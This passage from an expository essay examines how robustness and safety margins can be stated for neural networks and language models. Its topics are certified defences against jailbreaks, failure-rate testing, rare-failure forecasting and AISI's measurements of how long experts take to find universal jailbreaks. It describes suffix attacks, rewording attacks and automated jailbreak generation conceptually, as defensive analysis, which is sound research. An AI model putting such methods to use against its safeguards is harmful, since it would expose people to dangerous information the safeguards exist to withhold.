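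Another task in the competition came from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of its questions ask whether the estimate is monotonic, meaning that it always moves in the expected direction as a sensor reading rises. Toxicologists have to assume something similar about doses, but a program can check it for these networks. Seven programs settled all 62 questions, proving 45 and refuting 17.

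### What happens with images

The winning program of 2026, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 requirements for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. Another task concerned camera movement, a more natural change than a perturbation of every pixel. The program proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For some simplified networks that read traffic signs, it refuted 36 of the 45 requirements and proved none.

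Verification works better when developers train a network to keep its bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way, which they call state-of-the-art. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column gives the share of images that α,β-CROWN couldn't settle within 1,000 seconds.

| Images and largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
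|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is far more accurate than the certified network. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, while the certified network gets 43% of unaltered images wrong. Undecided cases explain little of the difference, since certified accuracy would still be under 37% if all of them proved robust.

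The training is a more likely cause. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observed that exact methods could handle moderately large networks only if the training limited what the networks could express. Developers who want proofs at eight brightness levels must therefore accept a classifier that few people would want to use.

The software that produces the proofs can also have faults. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised eight of the thirteen programs for at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the program in fourth place had 94. On a set of small vision transformers, one program reported proofs of all 200 requirements, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The organisers can't easily tell whether the extra proofs are right, because the task's designers had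 removed most cases with known counterexamples. A long-term aim of the competition is to make programs produce proofs that others can check.

Rounding also leaves a small doubt about certificates, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round at every step. An input very close to a boundary may get different answers on different machines.

### Limiting the slope from the start

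Safe distance is reserve divided by slope, so designers can also enlarge it by limiting the slope. The layer-by-layer bound for AlexNet was enormous because it multiplies the stretch factors of eight weight layers. If designers constrain every layer so that it never enlarges a change, each factor is at most 1, and so is their product. A lead of 5 points over the runner-up then guarantees a safe distance of 2.5. Calculating this distance takes a single run of the network.

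It is hard to get a large lead from a network whose slope cannot exceed 1. Multiplying all the scores by ten would increase the lead but break the constraint. A layer that never increases the distance between two inputs may also shrink the differences that distinguish a cat from a dog, and eight such layers in a row can leave very little of them. The true slope is then well below 1, and the guaranteed distance is smaller than the real one.

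Cohen and colleagues described bounds on the slope of a whole network as very loose for networks that can express complicated functions. They also compared methods on smaller images. With a large network, their own method certified more images at every radius than its strongest rival, which was not a Lipschitz approach. That comparison is seven years old, so it is weak evidence about the best Lipschitz-bounded networks today.

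### A vote among noisy copies

The method that Cohen and colleagues favoured, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. A program makes many copies of an image, adds independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability at least p, with p above one half, then no change to the image with an L2 length below

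R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. As before, Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile.

To see why, suppose the network classifies a share p of the noisy copies of a photograph as "cat", and an attacker shifts the photograph by a distance r. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. This removes few cat votes if the misclassified images lie where the shift barely changes how common they are, and removes the most if they lie as far as possible in the direction of the shift, where they become much more common.

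The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If a share p of the copies falls on the cat side, that boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the photograph. Ford and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error. The vote changes only when the photograph crosses the boundary, which takes a change of at least that length. Any other classifier with the same votes withstands changes at least as large.

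Ford and colleagues had to assume that the boundary was flat. For Cohen and colleagues, a flat boundary is the worst case, so their guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the votes alone.

The result has the same form as a beam's margin. Later researchers showed that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of change in the image. It reaches zero when p is one half, where the majority disappears. Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore a reserve, and dividing it by its maximum slope, 1/σ, gives R. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the output of the network inside it can still change just as steeply as before.

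With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the normal quantile is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. The certificate covers changes of up to five levels (5/255) in every value, but not the eight levels usually allowed in attacks on CIFAR-10. Covering eight levels with the same noise would require about 99.975% of the copies to agree.

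### The price of the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower bound on p, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needed 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the bound on p is 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Using ten times as many copies would increase the radius by only 14%, to about 4.4σ.

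More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. The best results on ImageNet in 2019 show the cost:

| Certified L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For comparison, the search on AlexNet found errors at an average distance of about 2.5. These smoothed classifiers could guarantee a correct answer at that distance for 12% to 19% of photographs.

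Researchers have since improved the method by using an image-generating model to remove much of the noise from each copy before classifying it. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) note in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the best amount of noise differs from image to image, so they use a second network to choose the level for each one. An attacker might try to change that choice, so they smooth the second network as well and certify that its choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

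On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues' method raised certified accuracy by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0, compared with earlier methods that vary the noise. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%. They report that the method adds about 60% to the computation for each prediction.

### Small changes to many pixels

Smoothing with normal noise gives a radius in the L2 norm, which is divided by the square root of the number of inputs to convert it to the L-infinity norm. An L2 radius of 1.16 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 5.3 levels. In a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius allows changes of only about 0.8 of a level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

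Attacks on ImageNet are usually allowed to change every value in an image by up to four levels, which can produce a total change with an L2 length of about 6.1. Certifying that distance with 100,000 noisy copies would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.6, but the best noise levels in the table above were between 0.25 and 1. Blum and colleagues and, separately, Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that other noise distributions have a similar limit in high dimensions.

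Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose we split every pixel into four identical ones. Averaging each group of four cuts the noise in half, so the classifier can tolerate twice as much, and the L2 radius doubles. The square root of the number of inputs also doubles, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. Repeating pixels therefore does no harm, but adding fine detail does if the classifier relies on it, because noise destroys that detail first.

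### Votes on a prompt

Researchers who want certificates for language models use random edits, because they can't add normally distributed noise to a word. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and takes a majority vote on whether the replies comply with a harmful request. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

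Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two open models with 7 billion weights each, using attacks built from 500 harmful requests. The success rate never dropped abruptly to zero. It decayed exponentially, and for one attack on Llama 2 it was close to

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters. This gives 4.4% for six changes, and it never falls below 1.3%.

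They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, in which an attack still succeeds with a small probability ε after at least k of its characters are changed. In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. At least six of the changes fall within the suffix about 97% of the time. If ε is 5%, each copy then resists the attack with a probability of at least about 92%. The vote makes the attack even less likely to succeed, and they conclude that ten copies are enough to stop it at least 95% of the time.

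This conclusion requires ε to hold for the particular suffix the attacker uses, but the measured rates are averages over many attacks. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives every edit and the rest survive none. The average success rate is 5%, but voting never stops the suffixes that survive, however many copies it uses. An attacker who knew about the vote would look for those suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't adapt to the random edits, and they acknowledge that their fitted curves may not hold for other models and attacks.

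### Erasing and hiding words

Erase-and-check, another method from 2023, needs no assumption about how fragile an attack is. It erases tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens, erasing between 0 and 20 tokens from the end produces 21 versions, one of which is the original request. The method therefore rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original request.

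The drawback is that a harmless prompt has 21 chances of setting off a false alarm. The method also needs much more computation if the added tokens can be anywhere, because a prompt of 100 tokens has 166,751 versions with at most three tokens missing. If the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it, none of the versions is the original request.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead hide most of the user's tokens in each copy and take a vote on whether to refuse. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy shows 10 of them at random, and an attacker changes 5. About 58% of the copies contain none of the changed tokens, so their votes stay the same. The attacker can flip at most the other 42%, so a refusal is safe if more than 92% of the original votes were to refuse.

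This soon stops working as the changes get larger. If the attacker replaces 20 tokens, only about 10% of the copies remain untouched, and no guarantee is possible. Leaving half of them untouched would mean showing only three of the 100 tokens in each copy, and a model can rarely recognise a dangerous request from three tokens.

Cheng and colleagues print a condition for a certificate that is too weak. If P is the share of untouched copies, refusals must lead by more than 2 − 2P to survive an attacker who flips all the other votes, but the printed formula requires a lead of only 1 − 2P. In the example with five changed tokens, the formula would certify any majority, even 51%, although the attacker could flip 42% of the votes. Certified distances calculated from it are therefore unreliable.

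Their measured results don't depend on it. The method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. They trained the model to handle hidden tokens and report a usefulness score of 94.1% on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that edit characters.

### Long conversations

All these methods certify a single prompt, but an attacker can continue the conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) considers conversations in which each turn has a certified probability of at least 0.95 of staying safe. Multiplying these probabilities guarantees that a whole conversation stays safe with probability at least 0.95^20, or about 0.36, for 20 turns, and about 0.08 for 50. To keep the guarantee above 0.9, the conversation would have to end after two turns.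 This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a system with an independent 5% risk on every turn does become unsafe that quickly.

Liu and colleagues try to do better by sorting the states of a conversation into groups and bounding the risk within each group and between groups. For GPT-4o, this raised the certified probability of staying safe for five turns from 0.44 to 0.55. For ten turns it was 0.32. For the older LLaMA-2, it fell to 0.02 after 20 turns. Against an attack that escalates gradually from harmless requests, GPT-4o stayed safe for five turns in 78% of trials.

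They also propose a bound based on β, the probability that a turn keeps the conversation safe and preserves most of its margin. They say this improves on simple multiplication if β exceeds the worst-case probability of staying safe, but the true β can't exceed that probability, because any turn that does both also stays safe. The values they use for LLaMA-2, 0.79 and 0.78, are estimates from about 100 samples per group. Estimating a worst case this way is much weaker than proving it, because random sampling can easily miss the worst case, just as adding random noise rarely produces an adversarial example.

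The formal guarantee covers only attacks that change at most five characters in each message. Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't cover the escalating attack, which works through the meaning of the messages.

### The stated distance and the real load

The main objection to certificates is that they cover every change within a stated distance, while people care about changes of meaning. In Franco's tests of recent language models, encoding a request almost never worked, but a persuasive rewording in plain English sometimes did. Such a rewording may replace nearly every token, so a certificate for five characters or five tokens would not cover it.

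One competition task tries to certify that a small network still classifies a sentence correctly when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one about medical advice and one about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine. They had each sentence reworded in several ways, converted the results into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verification program then checked whether the network classified every point in the box correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that the best programs settled all 1,080 questions, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof covers any new rewording that falls inside the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

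Defenders of certificates can reply that every engineering margin is also relative to a stated load. A beam with 50 kN to spare has a margin even though it may still rust through, and a knockdown factor for well-made cylinders doesn't cover badly made ones. By the same standard, a proof that covers changes of eight brightness levels establishes a real margin against those changes.

That is correct, but engineers choose a beam's stated load by studying what the beam will carry. For ACAS Xu, the stated region is a range of flight conditions, so the proof covers situations that an aircraft may meet. The limit of eight brightness levels is a convenient research standard, and changes made by cameras or attackers can fall outside it. For a language model, the attacker chooses the input and can choose one that the certificate doesn't cover.

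## Can a margin be stated as a failure rate or a cost of attack?

A certificate covers changes within a stated distance, and nobody has found a distance between texts that matches what people care about. Without such a distance, a developer can still estimate how often a model fails or measure how much work it takes to make it fail. Safety engineers have long used failure rates for software, and cryptographers measure security by the work an attacker must do.

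### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%, so a tester who sees 3,000 successes and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, the bound is

p < 3/n

because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

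The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests, so showing a very low failure rate takes a great many tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, a tester running one copy would wait 10 billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. Ten copies would cut this to about 114,000 years. Holloway cites their work for a one-hour mission with the same chance of failure, where a single copy needs more than a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. For 95% confidence, the 3/n rule requires three times the average wait without a failure.

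Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach a rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Language models are easier to test than an aircraft's control program in one respect, because developers can run many copies on separate prompts. The control program handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't make its flights go faster. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing for the same target. But language models have far more users. A million tests without a failure put the failure rate below three in a million,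 which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day if people send a billion prompts a day.

Ladkin notes that the method also requires the tester to recognise every failure. This is a serious problem for language models, since the five judge models in Franco's tests often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful. The software must also stay exactly the same throughout, so a developer who retrains a model has to start counting again.

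### A rate for one set of conditions

The 3/n rule doesn't bound the failure rate on inputs from a different source. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. In that mode the program shows technicians its internal data and stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records usually leave out such episodes, so they may show years without a failure. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces the same combination by accident, the program fails each time, although the customer's inputs match the supplier's in every other way.

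Conditions that nobody thinks of as inputs can matter too. The developers of one moderately critical program had deliberately tried to avoid depending on satellite navigation signals, and they assured its assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

When conditions change, a system's failure rate can change by no more than the total variation between the old and new distributions of inputs. Total variation, which Evans and colleagues used for next-token probabilities, limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can change, including the set on which the system fails. A failure rate therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to total variation, the same as the beam's.

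The problem is that the reserve is small. Suppose a developer can tolerate failures on ten prompts in a million and has shown that a model fails on at most one in a million. The reserve is nine in a million. If one prompt in a thousand is of a new kind, the distribution of prompts may have changed, in total variation, by over a hundred times the reserve. The failure rate might still stay low, but the test record can't guarantee it.

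An attacker changes the distribution completely. Suppose one random attempt in a million makes a model fail. A million attempts then produce at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000

or about 63%. Someone who gets hints along the way needs far fewer attempts. If each reply revealed which half of a million prompts contained the one that works, twenty replies would be enough to find it. Real models don't give such clear hints, but the gradient search of 2023 found suffixes that random typing would almost never produce.

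### Multiplying two modest rates

Engineers who can't directly demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion may try to reach it by combining less reliable parts. Holloway describes a plan in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the vote could be extremely reliable even if each version fails once in 10,000 hours. Several experiments found that they don't fail independently, and showing independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as demonstrating the failure rate directly.

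*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a more careful kind of multiplication. One channel does the whole job, and testers estimate that it fails dangerously on one demand in a thousand. A second channel only brings the system to a safe state when the first one fails. It is simple enough that it may have no faults at all, and the assessor puts the chance that it has any at one in a thousand. The assessor also allows one in 100,000 for something that defeats both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. The total risk is then about

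1/100,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000)

or 1.1 in 100,000. The multiplication is legitimate because the second number is the chance that the simple channel has any fault, which doesn't depend on the input that arrives.

A neural network could serve as the first channel in a machine that a simple rule can stop safely. A chatbot also has a safe state, because it can refuse to answer, but nobody knows how to write a simple, checkable program that recognises every dangerous reply.

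### Forecasting failures that tests haven't found

When a language model refuses a dangerous request, the probability that it would have complied might be one in ten or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures among far more prompts than they test. They convert the probability p of the unwanted behaviour into a score,

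score = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line relates the score to the logarithm of the number of prompts in which one would expect to find a score that high. Extending it predicts the highest score in a much larger set.

A straight line means the score rises by a fixed amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability p of 10^-8, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^-4. The logarithm of p has halved, and it will halve again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is 1% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, 10% for 100,000 and 32% for a million. Somebody who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure.

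Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the most successful of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be to get the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

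Across all settings, the average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A developer could allow for a tenfold error by requiring a safety factor of ten, but more than a quarter of these forecasts were too high or too low by more than that.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful reply, which takes little compute to calculate but is much lower than the probability of any harmful reply. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled many replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a word that would indicate harm. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce a harmful reply more than half the time.

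Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful reply with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal numbers to make it less safe, collect replies from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered version is a thousand times as likely as the original to write some harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies from the original model would probably contain no failure. It requires access to the model's weights and, again, a reliable judge.

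Their results show that testing one reply per prompt can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to several open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

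The probabilities also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One request, for ways to demean someone, had an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion of getting a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4. The most successful of the 25 rewordings had a probability of 1.5 in a thousand, about 300 million times as high. Estimates in the trillionths are hard to check, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

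Angell and colleagues could still use measurements from a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest fairly accurately. This is easier than forecasting the risk in real use. Each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request in the untested group also had a version in the measured group, and the untested group was only about twice as large.

### When the straight line fails

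Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same source as later ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model. According to Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the forecast also needs the highest scores to continue along a straight line beyond the tested range, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be riskiest. If one prompt in a hundred million belongs to a dangerous kind, a test of a million will probably miss it, while ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. Even a line that fits the test scores well will then describe only the common prompts.

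They tested the method on real chatbot prompts flagged as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They also prove that two distributions of prompts can be arbitrarily close, by KL divergence or 1-Wasserstein distance, and still differ enormously in their worst scores once the number of prompts is large enough. The forecast error therefore cannot be bounded using those distances alone.

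Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make it easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test group and a large group standing in for real use, forecast the large group's results from the small group's, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

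This resembles putting ribs on a cylinder, since it changes the structure instead of the calculation. But the largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on the kinds of prompt used in training. Training against a score can also make the score misleading, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training.

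Underestimating a failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it by the same factor. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and wasted effort. It proposes a scoring method that lets the user decide how much worse one error is than the other. Engineers make the same choice when they set a knockdown factor near the bottom of the test results instead of at the average.

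### Security measured in computation

Cryptographers start by assuming that someone is looking for the worst case. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and AES-128, a common modern cipher, has 2^128 possible keys. A billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. The amount of computation this search takes is what protects the message. The fraction of keys that work isn't a useful failure rate here, because the attacker chooses which keys to try.

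Ciphers are protected by the kind of abrupt change that makes bridges and neural networks dangerous. Designers make ciphers so that flipping a single bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right therefore produces the same kind of nonsense as a random one, and the attacker can't tell that it is close. An attacker gets much more guidance from a neural network, because a search can follow the slope of its scores.

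For ciphers, "security margin" has the more specific meaning of the number of rounds beyond those that the best known attacks can break. AES-128 scrambles the message in ten rounds, and the best attacks that are clearly faster than trying every key work only on versions with up to seven, which leaves a margin of three. Nobody has proved that such an attack on all ten rounds is impossible. Confidence in the cipher comes from decades of public attempts to break it, and confidence in adversarially trained image classifiers also comes largely from public attempts to break them.

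This kind of margin can also vanish suddenly. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and finding two files with the same fingerprint was supposed to take about 2^64 steps. Researchers published a shortcut in 2004, and within a few years a laptop could find such a pair in under a minute.

Cryptographers allow for surprises by making the safety factor very large. If the most powerful attacker can manage 2^80 steps and breaking the cipher takes 2^128, the factor is 2^48, or about 280 trillion. A new method that cut the number of steps by a factor of a million would still leave a safety factor of 280 million. Each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no computation for the user, whereas developers of language models have nothing comparable to adjust.

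### Hours to defeat a safeguard

For language models, the best published measurements of the effort an attack takes come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests companies' safeguards by trying to get round them. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get round the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get round the second's.

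That is real progress. Because the expert could try anything, including attacks nobody had listed in advance, the figure doesn't depend on a distance between texts, which is an advantage over a certified radius. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. But it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the jailbroken systems give forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

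How long an attack takes depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, gives about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards.

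Whether seven hours is a large margin depends on the attacker. The safety factor is 84 against somebody who gives up after five minutes, but less than 0.2 against an expert prepared to spend a 40-hour week, so the safeguard should fail against the expert.

The seven hours an expert took is only an upper limit on the least time an equally skilled attacker would need, because a faster method may exist. Engineers need a lower limit on strength, and nobody has one for language models.

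An attack can also take much less time once someone has found it. AISI's expert defeated the first system in 10 minutes by finding and using a weakness that was already public, whereas the second required a new attack. If that attack were published, the next person might need only minutes. A universal jailbreak works for everyone who uses the model until the developer blocks it, whereas a stolen cipher key opens only the messages locked with that key.

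In February 2026, AISI (2026) announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. Once attacks can be automated, hours of expert work are a poor measure of safety, because an attacker can rent more computers much more easily than train more experts. Developers would then have to state how much computation an attack requires, as cryptographers do, but they would not have cryptographers' enormous safety factors.

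A defense that delays attackers only briefly can still be useful if somebody is watching. A safe that takes thirty minutes to open protects its contents if a guard passes every twenty. A company that runs its own model can look for attacks in progress, ban the attackers and block a jailbreak soon after it appears. Seven hours might be enough for that, although AISI's figures don't include how quickly companies respond. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer do any of this, because copies run on other people's computers.
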